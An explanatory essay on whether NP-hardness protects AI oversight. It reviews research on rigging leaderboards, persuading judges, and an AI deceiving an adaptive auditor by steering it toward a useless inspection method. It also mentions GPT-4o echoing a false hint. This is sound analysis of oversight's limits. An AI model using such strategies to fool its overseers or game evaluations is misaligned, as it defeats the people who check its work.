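# Does NP-hardness protect AI oversight against attackers that learn heuristics?

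## What does NP-hardness promise, and what does security need?

AI oversight is the practice of checking what AI systems produce and do. The overseer may be a person who reads code a model has written, a second model that scores the first one's answers, or a procedure such as a debate, in which two systems argue before a weaker judge. The attacker is anyone who wants the overseer to reach a wrong verdict, such as an AI system that gains when bad work passes or a developer who wants approval for an unsafe product. An overseer more capable than everyone it checks has little to fear. Other overseers need a barrier that holds even against more capable attackers. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, might provide one if fooling the overseer required solving an NP-hard problem. However, NP-hardness is a weaker guarantee than its name suggests,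 so this requirement might not stop a capable attacker.

### P, NP and reductions

A problem, in complexity theory, is a general question, and an instance is one concrete input to it. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses, each clause offers three alternatives, and the question is whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes every clause true. A small instance:

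(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three clauses, whatever d is. Anyone can find that by trial and error. A formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ settings, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try one by one.

The class P contains the problems that some fast algorithm solves. "Fast" here means, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, that the number of steps stays below some polynomial in the size of the input and that the algorithm always outputs the correct answer. An algorithm that works only on most inputs does not meet this definition. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a fast algorithm can check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use the example of Sudoku, where filling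 in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. 3-SAT is also in NP, since one pass through the formula shows whether a proposed setting works.

A reduction quickly translates instances of one problem into instances of another with the same answer. Suppose the problem is to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Each country gets three variables, "red", "green" and "blue", and the clause "red or green or blue". For each pair of neighbours and each colour, another clause rules out both countries having that colour, with one alternative repeated to fill the third place. Some setting of the variables satisfies this formula exactly when the map has a valid colouring, so a fast method for 3-SAT also gives one for map colouring. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook showed that every problem in NP reduces in this way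 to a question about logical formulas. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and planning. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

If P differs from NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, though most computer scientists believe it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 per cent in November 2026, just after Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. By the standards of security assumptions, the conjecture is well supported. The weak point of the oversight argument is in a later step, and a proof that P differs from NP would not fix it.

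### "Some instances" against "almost all instances"

Here are the two claims, each with its quantifiers.

- **Worst-case hardness:** if P differs from NP, then for every fast algorithm there are infinitely many instances of the NP-hard problem on which it fails.
- **Security:** every efficient attacker fails on almost all of the instances that actually arise.

The first claim includes the words "infinitely many" because a fast algorithm that failed on only finitely many instances could be fixed. A programmer could store the right answers to those instances in the program, and it would then be fast and always right. But infinitely many instances can still be a vanishing share of all instances, as the following NP-hard problem shows. The inputs are bit strings of even length. If the second half contains any 1, the answer is "no". If the second half is all zeros, the answer is "yes" exactly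 when the first half encodes a 3-SAT formula that can be satisfied. This problem is NP-hard because any 3-SAT instance becomes an instance of it when you append an equal number of zeros. Yet on 200-bit strings, a program that always prints "no" is right on all but at most one string in $2^{100}$.

That problem is artificial, and nobody would build an overseer on it, but it proves that we can't infer anything from NP-hardness alone about how often an attacker fails. For that we need other information, in particular the instance distribution, meaning the probabilities with which instances arise in the setting at hand. Of the worst-case claim and the security claim, only the security claim mentions a distribution.

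Average-case hardness lies between worst-case hardness and what security needs. It means that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2008), every efficient algorithm errs infinitely often on a problem that is intractable in the worst case, and errs with noticeable probability on one that is intractable on average. Cryptographic definitions of security are stricter still, requiring that any efficient attack succeed only with very small probability. In making a different point, Bogdanov and Trevisan describe an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on 70 per cent of inputs and in exponential time on the other 30, and find it absurd to call that efficient on average. An attacker could still use such an algorithm to succeed on 70 per cent of inputs, which is far more often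 than those definitions allow.

Bogdanov and Trevisan list it as a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average, and they review results showing that certain natural proof techniques cannot establish this. Cryptographers instead assume directly that particular functions are one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to invert on randomly drawn inputs.

### A hard problem with easy instances

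PARTITION is the classical NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. A list of 100 numbers has $2^{100}$ possible splits (counting mirror images separately), so trying them all is impractical.

If all 100 numbers are below 1,000, a table can solve the problem. It has one row per number and one column for each sum from 0 to half the total. The entry in row i and column s is "yes" if some selection from the first i numbers adds up to exactly s. Each entry can be worked out from the row above, because it is "yes" only when the earlier numbers can make either s or s minus the i-th number. The final entry in the last row is the answer. The numbers add up to at most 99,900, so the table has at most about 50,000 columns and 5 million entries, each of which takes a couple of look-ups. An ordinary laptop fills the table almost at once,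 and the answer is exact for every list of this kind.

This does not prove that P equals NP, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. Writing a number down takes only as many symbols as it has digits, while the width of the table grows with the number's value. Mertens (2003) explains in *The Easiest Hard Problem* that, for N numbers no larger than A, the search space shrinks from $2^N$ splits to about N × A possible values, but the input is only about N log A bits long. The list above takes about 1,000 bits. If each of the 100 numbers had 100 bits instead, the input would be ten times as long, but the table would have about $6 \times 10^{33}$ entries, more than the number of possible splits. The hard instances of PARTITION need numbers of this kind, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the list. Reductions from 3-SAT routinely produce them.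 The textbook construction gives every variable and every clause its own digit position, so a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a list of numbers about 250 digits long.

With small numbers, you rarely need even the table. Hayes (2002), in *The Easiest Hard Problem*, an article for lay readers that shares its title with Mertens's paper, counted how many of the 10 billion lists of ten numbers between 1 and 10 can be split evenly, or to within 1 if the total is odd. The count was 9,989,770,790, and almost any sensible method finds such a split. Hayes then drew ten numbers up to 1,024 and got a list with exactly one even split, which the usual shortcuts miss.

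So an overseer that relied on PARTITION would be secure or defenceless depending on how large the numbers are, even though the proof of NP-hardness is the same in both cases.

### Near misses, fixed sizes and chosen instances

The theory so far concerns exact solutions, but an approximate one may be enough for an attacker. A simple method splits Hayes's difficult list, which totals 5,280, into two groups whose sums differ by 32. That split would fail if the overseer demanded equal sums, but it would pass if the overseer tolerated a difference of 1 per cent. Similarly, in 3-SAT, a random setting makes a clause false only when all three alternatives fail. This happens one time in eight if they involve different variables, so a random setting satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. That may be enough to get past an overseer that spot-checks only a handful of clauses.

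Approximation has its own hardness results, which have recently become stronger. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique, semidefinite programming. This closes part of the gap for an overseer that accepts only solutions better than the technique guarantees. But these results also concern the worst case, so they don't establish how often instances are hard. How good an approximation is also depends on what it is measured against. For 100 random real numbers between 0 and 1, the formulas Mertens gives put the best achievable difference around $10^{-29}$ and the result of the best fast heuristic known at the time around $10^{-7}$. The heuristic's difference is tiny relative to the total but some twenty-two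 orders of magnitude larger than the optimum.

NP-hardness is also asymptotic, meaning it describes how running time grows as instances grow without limit, but an attacker faces instances of some fixed size. For n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes $2^{n/100}$ steps finishes in 1,024 steps, although its exponential running time counts as slow, while one that takes $n^{50}$ steps needs $10^{150}$, although its polynomial running time counts as fast.

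Events in October 2026 gave an extreme example of the same mismatch. Researchers had widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, though P and NP may still differ. OpenAI announced another refutation the same week. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula with that many. Refuting the hypothesis therefore made no difference to anyone solving actual formulas. Similarly, an overseer could not learn from a proof that P differs from NP whether formulas with 500 variables are safe.

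Finally, security depends on who chooses the instance. A cryptographer who sets up a code draws the key at random from a distribution chosen for its difficulty, and can make the key longer if computers improve. Overseers seldom have that freedom, because the instance usually comes from the task or from the attacker. An AI system that can produce a thousand candidate outputs and submit any of them needs only one easy instance among them. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* makes the corresponding point about codes, that the attacker's worst case is the defender's best case, which is of little interest to analyse. But if the overseer has to solve the NP-hard problem, such as finding a flaw hidden in a large design, an attacker who picks the instance can search for the hardest ones, and worst-case hardness then helps the attacker.

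### Heuristics, written and learned

A heuristic is a method that often works but has no guarantee on every instance. The simplest one for PARTITION is the greedy method, which takes the numbers from largest to smallest and adds each to the group with the smaller sum so far. The list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 can be split evenly, since 8 + 7 equals 6 + 5 + 4. The greedy method instead puts 8 in one group and 7 in the other, then adds 6 to the 7 and 5 to the 8. Both groups now sum to 13, so placing the 4 leaves a difference of 4. Mertens uses this list to compare the greedy method with a subtler heuristic by Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp, which repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. It ends with a difference of 2, which is closer but also misses the even split.

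As Hayes explains, worst-case analysis rejects an algorithm that fails on even one instance, so neither method counts as a solution to PARTITION. Yet the greedy method almost always finds a perfect split for a thousand random numbers no greater than 10. An attacker has no reason to care that it fails on other instances. It also matters little to the attacker whether a heuristic fails by running too long or by giving a wrong answer, a distinction Bogdanov and Trevisan draw. Solutions to problems in NP are quick to check, so an attacker can discard the wrong ones, give up on the slow ones and move on to another instance, provided that failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them.

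People devised the greedy method, whereas a learned heuristic comes from training on examples or from automated search. Training can exploit regularities in the instance distribution. For example, a simple way to generate 3-SAT formulas with a guaranteed solution is to pick a secret setting of the variables, write random clauses, and discard any clause that the setting makes false. For any three variables, there are eight ways to choose which are negated, and this procedure excludes exactly one. Across the remaining seven, each variable appears four times in the form that agrees with the secret setting and three times in the opposite form. If a variable occurs 300 times in a formula, its more frequent form therefore reveals its secret value with a probability above 99 per cent. A neural network trained on solved formulas from this generator could learn this pattern without any theory, because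 counting the two forms lowers its error. It would then solve large instances of an NP-hard problem by doing little more than choosing each variable's more frequent form, and this would have no bearing on whether P equals NP.

Real instances have regularities that nobody planted and may be much harder to describe. A school's timetable resembles last year's, and programs from one company are written in similar ways. A programmer has to notice such a pattern before putting it into a heuristic, while training can find patterns that no person has put into words. How often it does so on problems that matter is an empirical question that can't be answered from NP-hardness.

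NP-hardness does apply to learned heuristics in one respect. A trained network that runs for a polynomial number of steps is a polynomial-time algorithm, so if P ≠ NP, it fails on infinitely many instances. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), notes that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible set of weights fails on a problem such as finding large groups of mutual friends in a social network. He also allows that P ≠ NP could hold while solvers and neural networks do well on the problems people care about. Unlike the table for PARTITION, a learned heuristic depends on the distribution it came from. If the generator changes so that both forms of each variable appear equally often, the network that learned to count votes does no better than guessing.

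## Which claims about AI oversight rest on NP-hardness?

The broadest version of the claim comes from Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay by Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab. Adams objects to arguing about dangerous AI in terms of "intelligence", which has no technical definition, and prefers "hardness", which has one and applies to every computing entity, however clever. Adams therefore proposes building obstacles around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. The essay's examples are satisfying a logical formula, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load. All three are NP-complete, meaning they are both NP-hard and in NP.

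Applied to an overseer, the argument runs as follows.

1. To get a wrong verdict from the overseer, the attacker must solve problem X.
2. X is NP-hard.
3. No efficient attacker can solve an NP-hard problem.
4. So no efficient attacker can get a wrong verdict.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must lie in one of them. Premise 1 fails if the overseer accepts an approximate solution to X, or if the attacker finds a route that avoids X. Attackers often find such routes in computer security. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped the private cables of data centres and put backdoors into software, none of which required a breakthrough in the mathematics of encryption.

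Premise 2 can fail because the proof contains a mistake, as in one of the cases below, or because the proof covers a general problem while the overseer poses only an easy special case, such as PARTITION with small numbers. Premise 3 is false as stated, since an attacker that fails on some instances of X may still succeed on every instance the overseer poses. Whether it does depends on who chooses the instances, how large they are and whether the attacker needs an exact solution.

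Few researchers make the whole argument. Most have proved a version of premise 2 for some task similar to fooling an overseer, and have drawn more cautious conclusions from it.

### Rigging a leaderboard

The clearest case concerns leaderboards, which rank AI models by their results on a suite of tests. Researchers and customers judge models by these rankings, so a developer gains by raising a model's rank without improving the model. The most direct way is to train it on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ask how many of a suite's datasets a developer must train a chosen model on to bring it to first place.

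The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the datasets. Under the Borda count, a voting rule, the best of n models on a dataset earns n − 1 points, the next earns n − 2, and so on down to 0, and the model with the highest total wins. The mean win rate, which is common on leaderboards, is the share of models that a given model equals or beats on a dataset, itself included, averaged over all datasets. If no two models tie on any dataset, both rules produce the same ranking, because a model's win rate on a dataset is its Borda points plus one, divided by n.

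Suppose that three datasets rank four models, of which T belongs to the developer:

- Dataset 1: A, B, C, T
- Dataset 2: A, C, T, B
- Dataset 3: B, A, T, C

T has 2 points, A has 8, B has 5 and C has 3. If the developer trains T on dataset 1 until it comes first there, T gains 3 points and each rival loses 1, but A still leads 7 to 5. Training on dataset 2 as well raises T to 7 points and lowers A to 6, so T wins. No single dataset would have been enough. Choosing datasets becomes harder with thousands of rivals, because each dataset takes points only from the models that T overtakes on it, so a selection that lowers one rival's score may leave another ahead of T.

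Gordienko and colleagues recognised this as a problem from election theory called shift bribery. Datasets are the voters and models are the candidates. Training on a dataset amounts to bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot without reordering the others. In the version that applies here, each voter has a fixed price however far the candidate moves, so the briber may as well buy the top spot. Earlier work had shown that shift bribery under the Borda count is NP-hard, even if all voters charge the same price.

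To apply this to leaderboards, the researchers turn any such election into one. Each voter becomes a dataset and each candidate becomes a model. A voter's first choice among n candidates scores (n − 1)/n on that voter's dataset, the second choice scores (n − 2)/n, and so on. A given budget is then enough to win the election exactly when it is enough to take first place on the leaderboard. Choosing the datasets is therefore NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate.

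Gordienko and colleagues warn that this is only a worst-case guarantee, and their experiments support the warning. For every model on two real leaderboards, they computed the smallest set of datasets that would rank it first. The leaderboards were BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, and MMLU in Stanford's HELM evaluation, with 57 subjects and 22 models. They compared four rules for choosing the winner, including pairwise majority, under which the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

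| Rule | How to find the smallest set | Median needed on BBH (of 24) | Median needed on MMLU (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of scores | Sort the datasets by possible gain | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | Count how many datasets must cross a threshold | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | Integer program, NP-hard in general | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | Integer program, NP-hard in general | 22 | 44.5 |

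Twenty-four tasks have $2^{24}$ subsets, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can try them all. The 57 MMLU subjects have about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$, too many for an ordinary computer to try. But the researchers who proved the problem NP-hard also solved it thousands of times, finding the exact minimum for every model on both leaderboards. They used integer-programming solvers, which search for the best combination of whole-number choices.

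NP-hardness doesn't predict which rule resists rigging. On BBH, the typical developer needs to train on fewer tasks under pairwise majority, where finding them is NP-hard in general, than under the arithmetic mean, where sorting is enough. The mean win rate resists rigging better because the developer must train on nearly the whole suite, which is more expensive and more likely to be detected. A developer who accepts the expense and the risk can train on all 24 tasks without any search.

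Even this protection is weaker than the medians suggest, because developers of strong models have more to gain than developers of typical models and need fewer datasets to reach first place. Under the mean win rate, about 150 of the 4,507 BBH models could reach first place with ten tasks or fewer, and about 22 of those with five or fewer. Their developers don't need to find the exact minimum. If all datasets cost the same, a known polynomial-time algorithm finds a solution with at most one more than 1.5 times the minimum number of datasets, so at most eight where five would be enough. However, these calculations assume that training on a dataset yields a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on others, so a real developer may need more datasets.

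### Persuading a judge

Many forms of oversight end with a judge, human or machine, who hears a case from the system under review. If persuasive cases were hard to find, the judge would have some protection. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) models persuasion as a choice of which facts to disclose. The listener starts with a probability for each possible state of the world and updates by the rules of probability as each fact rules out some states. The persuader looks for a set of facts that raises the listener's belief in some claim to at least a threshold p. The choice is difficult because one fact can change what another implies. For example, a suspect's owning the same kind of knife as the killer seems damning until the jury hears that a local shop gave away hundreds of them.

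According to Wojtowicz's theorem, this problem is NP-complete. A selection is easy to check but, in the worst case, hard to find. Wojtowicz offered the theorem to explain why persuasion has always taken so much skilled labour, for example in law and politics, not as a safeguard against AI.

The original proof of NP-hardness was wrong because it used only the threshold p = 1, where the persuader wants the listener to be certain. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, shows that this case is easy. All the facts are true, so disclosing more of them can only rule out more states. If any selection of facts makes the listener certain, disclosing all of them does too, so the persuader only needs to test full disclosure. Grastien then gives a new proof of NP-hardness that uses thresholds below 1, so the theorem still holds.

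The new proof starts from exact cover, the NP-complete problem of picking sets from a collection so that every element belongs to exactly one of the chosen sets. Each set becomes a fact that rules out two states for every element in the set, one in which the persuader's claim is false and a much less probable one in which it is true. To reach the threshold, the persuader must rule out every state in which the claim is false that facts can remove, while ruling out as few as possible in which it is true, and only an exact cover does both.

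In an instance of Grastien's construction with 30 elements and sets whose sizes total 90, the listener's belief in the claim starts at about 33.9 per cent. Disclosing every fact raises it to exactly 50 per cent, and only an exact cover reaches the threshold of about 50.27 per cent. No human judge holds beliefs to within a quarter of a percentage point, so a persuader who met such a case could disclose everything and do practically as well as one who had solved the NP-hard problem.

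Other instances are easy outright. Wojtowicz mentions a persuader whose facts are random measurements of some quantity and who wants the listener to believe that its average is high. The persuader only has to disclose the highest measurements. In a real dispute, the facts come from events, and nobody arranges them into an exact-cover puzzle. If 20 facts are worth mentioning, there are about a million possible selections, and a persuader who can predict the listener's reaction to each can try them all. Premise 1 is doubtful here too, since real audiences also respond to tone, repetition and falsehoods.

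### Playing against an overseer that learns

An overseer may also adapt. Suppose an auditor inspects an AI system's work every day using one of several methods, and gradually shifts towards the methods that have caught the most. The system could lead the auditor to favour a useless method, then exploit the auditor's reliance on it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compares this strategy to that of a pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money.

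Finding the best plan of this kind can be intractable. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers learners that rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Several standard learning algorithms behave this way. The attacker knows the learner's rule and plans a sequence of T moves. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a total payoff within cT of the best possible, where c is a positive constant. So in some games, such a planner falls short by an average of more than c per round, however long the game lasts.

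The proof turns a graph into a game. It starts from the problem of finding a large independent set, which is a set of points with no edges between them. For the graphs used in the proof, even telling whether the largest independent set is big or small is NP-hard. In the game, the attacker first "activates" a point, which draws the learner towards a corresponding action, and then "harvests" a payoff while the learner keeps choosing that action. Activating two points that share an edge makes an alarm action more attractive to the learner, which cuts the harvest short. A plan with a high total payoff therefore yields a large independent set.

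In games of this kind, a graph with 100 points gives the attacker 201 actions and a game of more than 600 million rounds. The games are also general-sum, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. In zero-sum games, where it always is, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that long-range planning is almost unnecessary. The attacker can work out the learner's current mix of actions and make the best immediate reply in each round. The average shortfall from the optimal plan then shrinks to zero against any learner that in the long run does about as well as its best single action would have done. The hardness result therefore offers no protection against an attacker who gains exactly what the overseer loses.

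Ahmadi and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the best payoff against a more naive learner, which always picks the action that would have done best against the attacker's past actions. Yet this learner can be very easy to exploit. In one of their examples, an attacker with two actions alternates between them and soon wins a point every other round, whereas the best fixed strategy it could announce in advance earns nothing.

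An attacker with few actions can compute its best plan exactly, using a table similar to the one for PARTITION. The table records the highest payoff for each combination of how often the attacker has used each action, so three actions and 25 rounds need only a few thousand entries. In experiments on random games of about this size, the average gain from deception was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum ones, where gains were consistently low. An overseer with a few kinds of audit and an attacker with a few kinds of misbehaviour would be closer to these games than to those in the hardness proofs.

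### Hiding the number of mistakes

*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) uses hardness most directly as a defence. Spelda and Stritecky ask whether anyone can predict how often a language model trained to respond safely to forbidden requests will fail to give the safe response. They measure these mistakes with Littlestone's dimension, which in learning theory is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best possible learner. Earlier work had proved, under an assumption about 3-SAT, that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number well. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that honest users and attackers are equally unable to predict the model's mistakes. They expect this "safety symmetry" to hurt attackers more, because attackers can't break the model in a predictable way, while honest users still benefit from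 the developer's testing and repairs.

The theorem assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis rather than P ≠ NP. This hypothesis extends the ordinary one to algorithms that make random choices, and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 is fast enough to refute both versions. The theorem is still valid as a conditional statement, but it no longer shows that Littlestone's dimension is hard to approximate. A weaker assumption might restore part of the result. Spelda and Stritecky also don't show that the theorem's hard instances, which come from a reduction, resemble a real model's safe responses, which come from its training.

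More basically, attackers have little use for the number of mistakes. To misuse a model, they need one harmful answer and the ability to recognise it. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible. They claim only that it is hard to steer a model towards precisely contradicting its safe responses if attackers can do no more than send prompts and don't know those responses. One of their own demonstrations shows how easily the second condition fails. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what follows from the difficulty of computing Littlestone's dimension and added a false hint, made by reversing the correct answer, and the model's reply followed the hint.

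### A limit on both sides

Adams's general claim doesn't depend on any of these theorems. Adams argues that AI systems face hard problems everywhere, as people do, so nobody should credit a future system with godlike powers. Gwern had already answered a similar argument by the writers Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, that steeply rising difficulty would keep AI from getting far ahead of people. Gwern accepts the theorems but thinks little follows from them, because a solver can settle for an approximate answer, exploit special features of its inputs or change the problem. For example, Adams cites the problem of finding the shortest round trip, but by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

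Gwern's more important point for oversight is that complexity bounds don't compare one solver with another. An attacker and an overseer may face the same exponential growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in how large a problem they can solve. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems, since they would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours. Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. Gwern calculates from the chess program Komodo's 2016 rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of single games, but 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. An overseer that must repeatedly outwit a stronger attacker faces the same problem. Hardness can also burden the overseer. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) proves that checking whether a set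 of ambiguous principles has any consistent reading is NP-complete.

Adams could reply that engineers can choose the problem, as cryptographers do, instead of relying on whatever difficulty they happen to find. That is a better proposal, but NP-hardness contributes little to it. Adams is right that a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would threaten practical cryptography. But even if P differs from NP, every cipher in use could be breakable, and nobody has shown that factoring, which the widely used RSA system relies on, is NP-hard.

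## Where do the hard instances lie?

Engineers who want to surround AI with hard problems, as Adams proposes, need to know which instances of those problems are hard. In the 1980s, simple programs easily solved random instances of many NP-complete problems. Zdeborová recounts in *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) that some computer scientists therefore came to believe that these problems were easy on average and that hard instances were difficult even to find. They held this belief until experiments in the early 1990s contradicted it.

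### A peak between two easy regions

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, searched for hard instances of four problems, including the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. They generated random networks with different average numbers of links per point and gave them to a backtracking program, which builds a solution one choice at a time and returns to an earlier choice when it gets stuck. Sparse networks had no such round trip, and the program soon ran out of possibilities. Dense networks had so many that it soon found one. Search time rose steeply in between, near the density at which round trips start to appear.

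Colouring a network so that linked points differ was a harder test, because earlier researchers had reported that it was almost always easy. Cheeseman and colleagues found that most random networks can be shrunk considerably without changing whether they can be coloured. With three colours, a point with at most two neighbours can always be coloured last, so a program can delete it, and each deletion can make others possible. A few rules of this kind reduced even networks that researchers had built by hand to be hard to trivial cases. When Cheeseman and colleagues kept only random networks that the rules could not shrink, the peak in computational effort appeared for colouring too. They conjectured that every NP-complete problem has a critical value of this kind, with its hard instances nearby, and that problems in P either have no such transition or have one only among instances of bounded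 size.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, ran large experiments on random formulas drawn from what is now the standard distribution for 3-SAT. Each formula has n variables and m clauses, and each clause is generated independently by choosing three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. Their backtracking procedure needed little effort when the clause ratio r = m/n was low, far more near r = 4.3, where about half of the formulas have solutions, and less again at higher ratios.

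*Can't Get No Satisfaction* (Hayes, 1997) explains this easy-hard-easy curve intuitively. With few clauses, a typical formula has many solutions, and a program often finds one quickly. With many clauses, contradictions turn up after only a few choices. Near the middle, a program can often set almost all the variables before it fails, so it has to explore most branches in full. The change from solvable to unsolvable is also abrupt. With 50 variables, almost any formula with 200 clauses has a solution, but few with 250 clauses do.

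The change from solvable to unsolvable becomes more abrupt as formulas grow, which is why researchers borrowed the term "phase transition" from physics. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, located the halfway point, where half of the formulas have solutions, for formulas with 20 to 300 variables. They usually solved 10,000 formulas at each ratio of clauses to variables they tried. At 20 variables, the halfway point is about 91 clauses, a ratio of 4.55. At 200 variables it is 854 clauses, a ratio of 4.27, and their best-fitting curve levels off at 4.258. The hardest formula they found in the region with few clauses was many times easier than the easiest formula without a solution near the halfway point.

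### Why the solutions run out

A short calculation shows that solutions must run out by r = 5.19. Take any one setting of the n variables. A random clause rules it out with probability 1/8, so the setting survives all rn clauses with probability $(7/8)^{rn}$. Since there are $2^n$ settings, the expected number of solutions is

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{rn} = 2^{\,n(1 - r/5.19)},$$

where 5.19 is ln 2 divided by ln(8/7). The probability that a formula has any solution is at most this expected number. For 1,000 variables and r = 5.5, the expected number is about $10^{-18}$, so practically no such formula has a solution.

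The experiments put the threshold almost one clause per variable lower than the calculation does. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues, in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, attribute the difference to interactions between clauses, which the calculation ignores. At r = 4.5 and 1,000 variables, nearly every formula has no solution, but the expected number of solutions is about $10^{40}$ because a tiny minority of formulas have enormous numbers of them.

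Solutions are so unevenly spread because they come in clusters. Suppose you fix a setting of 1,000 variables and draw 4,500 random clauses that it satisfies. Flipping a variable gives another solution unless some clause is satisfied by that variable alone. Each variable appears in 13.5 clauses on average, and in each of them it has a 1/7 chance of being the only variable that satisfies the clause. So about $e^{-13.5/7}$, or 14.5 per cent, of the variables can be flipped without breaking any clause. Flipping any one of these roughly 145 variables gives another solution, and flipping several at once often does too. A formula with 4.5 clauses per variable that has one solution therefore usually has a great many.

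Physicists used a non-rigorous method to calculate a threshold of about 4.267 for 3-SAT. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, studied formulas with k alternatives per clause instead of three. They proved that for every sufficiently large k there is a sharp threshold exactly where the physicists had predicted. They didn't specify how large k must be, but one half of their argument, as written, needs k to be at least 3,269, so the proof left 3-SAT open.

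In the autumn of 2026, Carenini proved that a sharp threshold exists for every k from 3 upwards. OpenAI gave another proof, which *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) presents more readably. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) then identified the threshold as the largest ratio at which the minimum share of violated clauses still tends to zero as formulas grow. For 3-SAT, Vorobyev's *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proved a bound close to the physicists' figure, and *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) lowered it to 4.26678429403, which matches that figure.

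These theorems all concern whether solutions exist, and none of them shows that solutions are hard to find, even at the threshold. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm doesn't make solutions easy to find in practice either. Majdoddin calculates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) that, at 4.26 clauses per variable, even an improved version can't overtake the best earlier algorithms until formulas have about $2^{10766}$ clauses.

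### Clusters, frozen variables and survey propagation

The physicists also explained why formulas just below the threshold are hard. At low ratios, as Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina write in *Survey propagation*, the solutions of a typical formula form one giant cluster, in which you can get from any solution to any other by changing a few variables at a time. Near r = 3.9, the cluster breaks into many smaller ones. To get from one to another, you have to change many variables at once, and the settings in between violate clauses. A local search, which improves a setting by small changes, then tends to get stuck at settings that still violate a few clauses.

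Close to the threshold, variables can also freeze. A variable is frozen in a cluster of solutions if it has the same value in all of them. Freezing makes search harder for programs that set variables one at a time, because one wrong value for a frozen variable rules out the whole cluster, and the contradiction may appear only after many more choices.

In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used this picture to design an algorithm called survey propagation. It estimates what most clusters have in common before it sets any variable. For every clause and every variable in it, the algorithm stores a number between 0 and 1, called a survey. This number estimates the share of clusters in which the clause depends on that variable because the values of the other two variables don't satisfy it.

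1. Give every survey a starting value, for example at random.
2. Recompute each survey from the surveys of neighbouring clauses, and repeat until the numbers settle.
3. For each variable, use the surveys to estimate in what share of clusters it must be true, must be false or is free.
4. Set the variable with the most lopsided shares to its favoured value, delete the clauses this satisfies and shorten the others that contain it.
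5. Return to step 2 with the smaller formula. Once the surveys have all dropped to zero, hand what is left to an ordinary local search.

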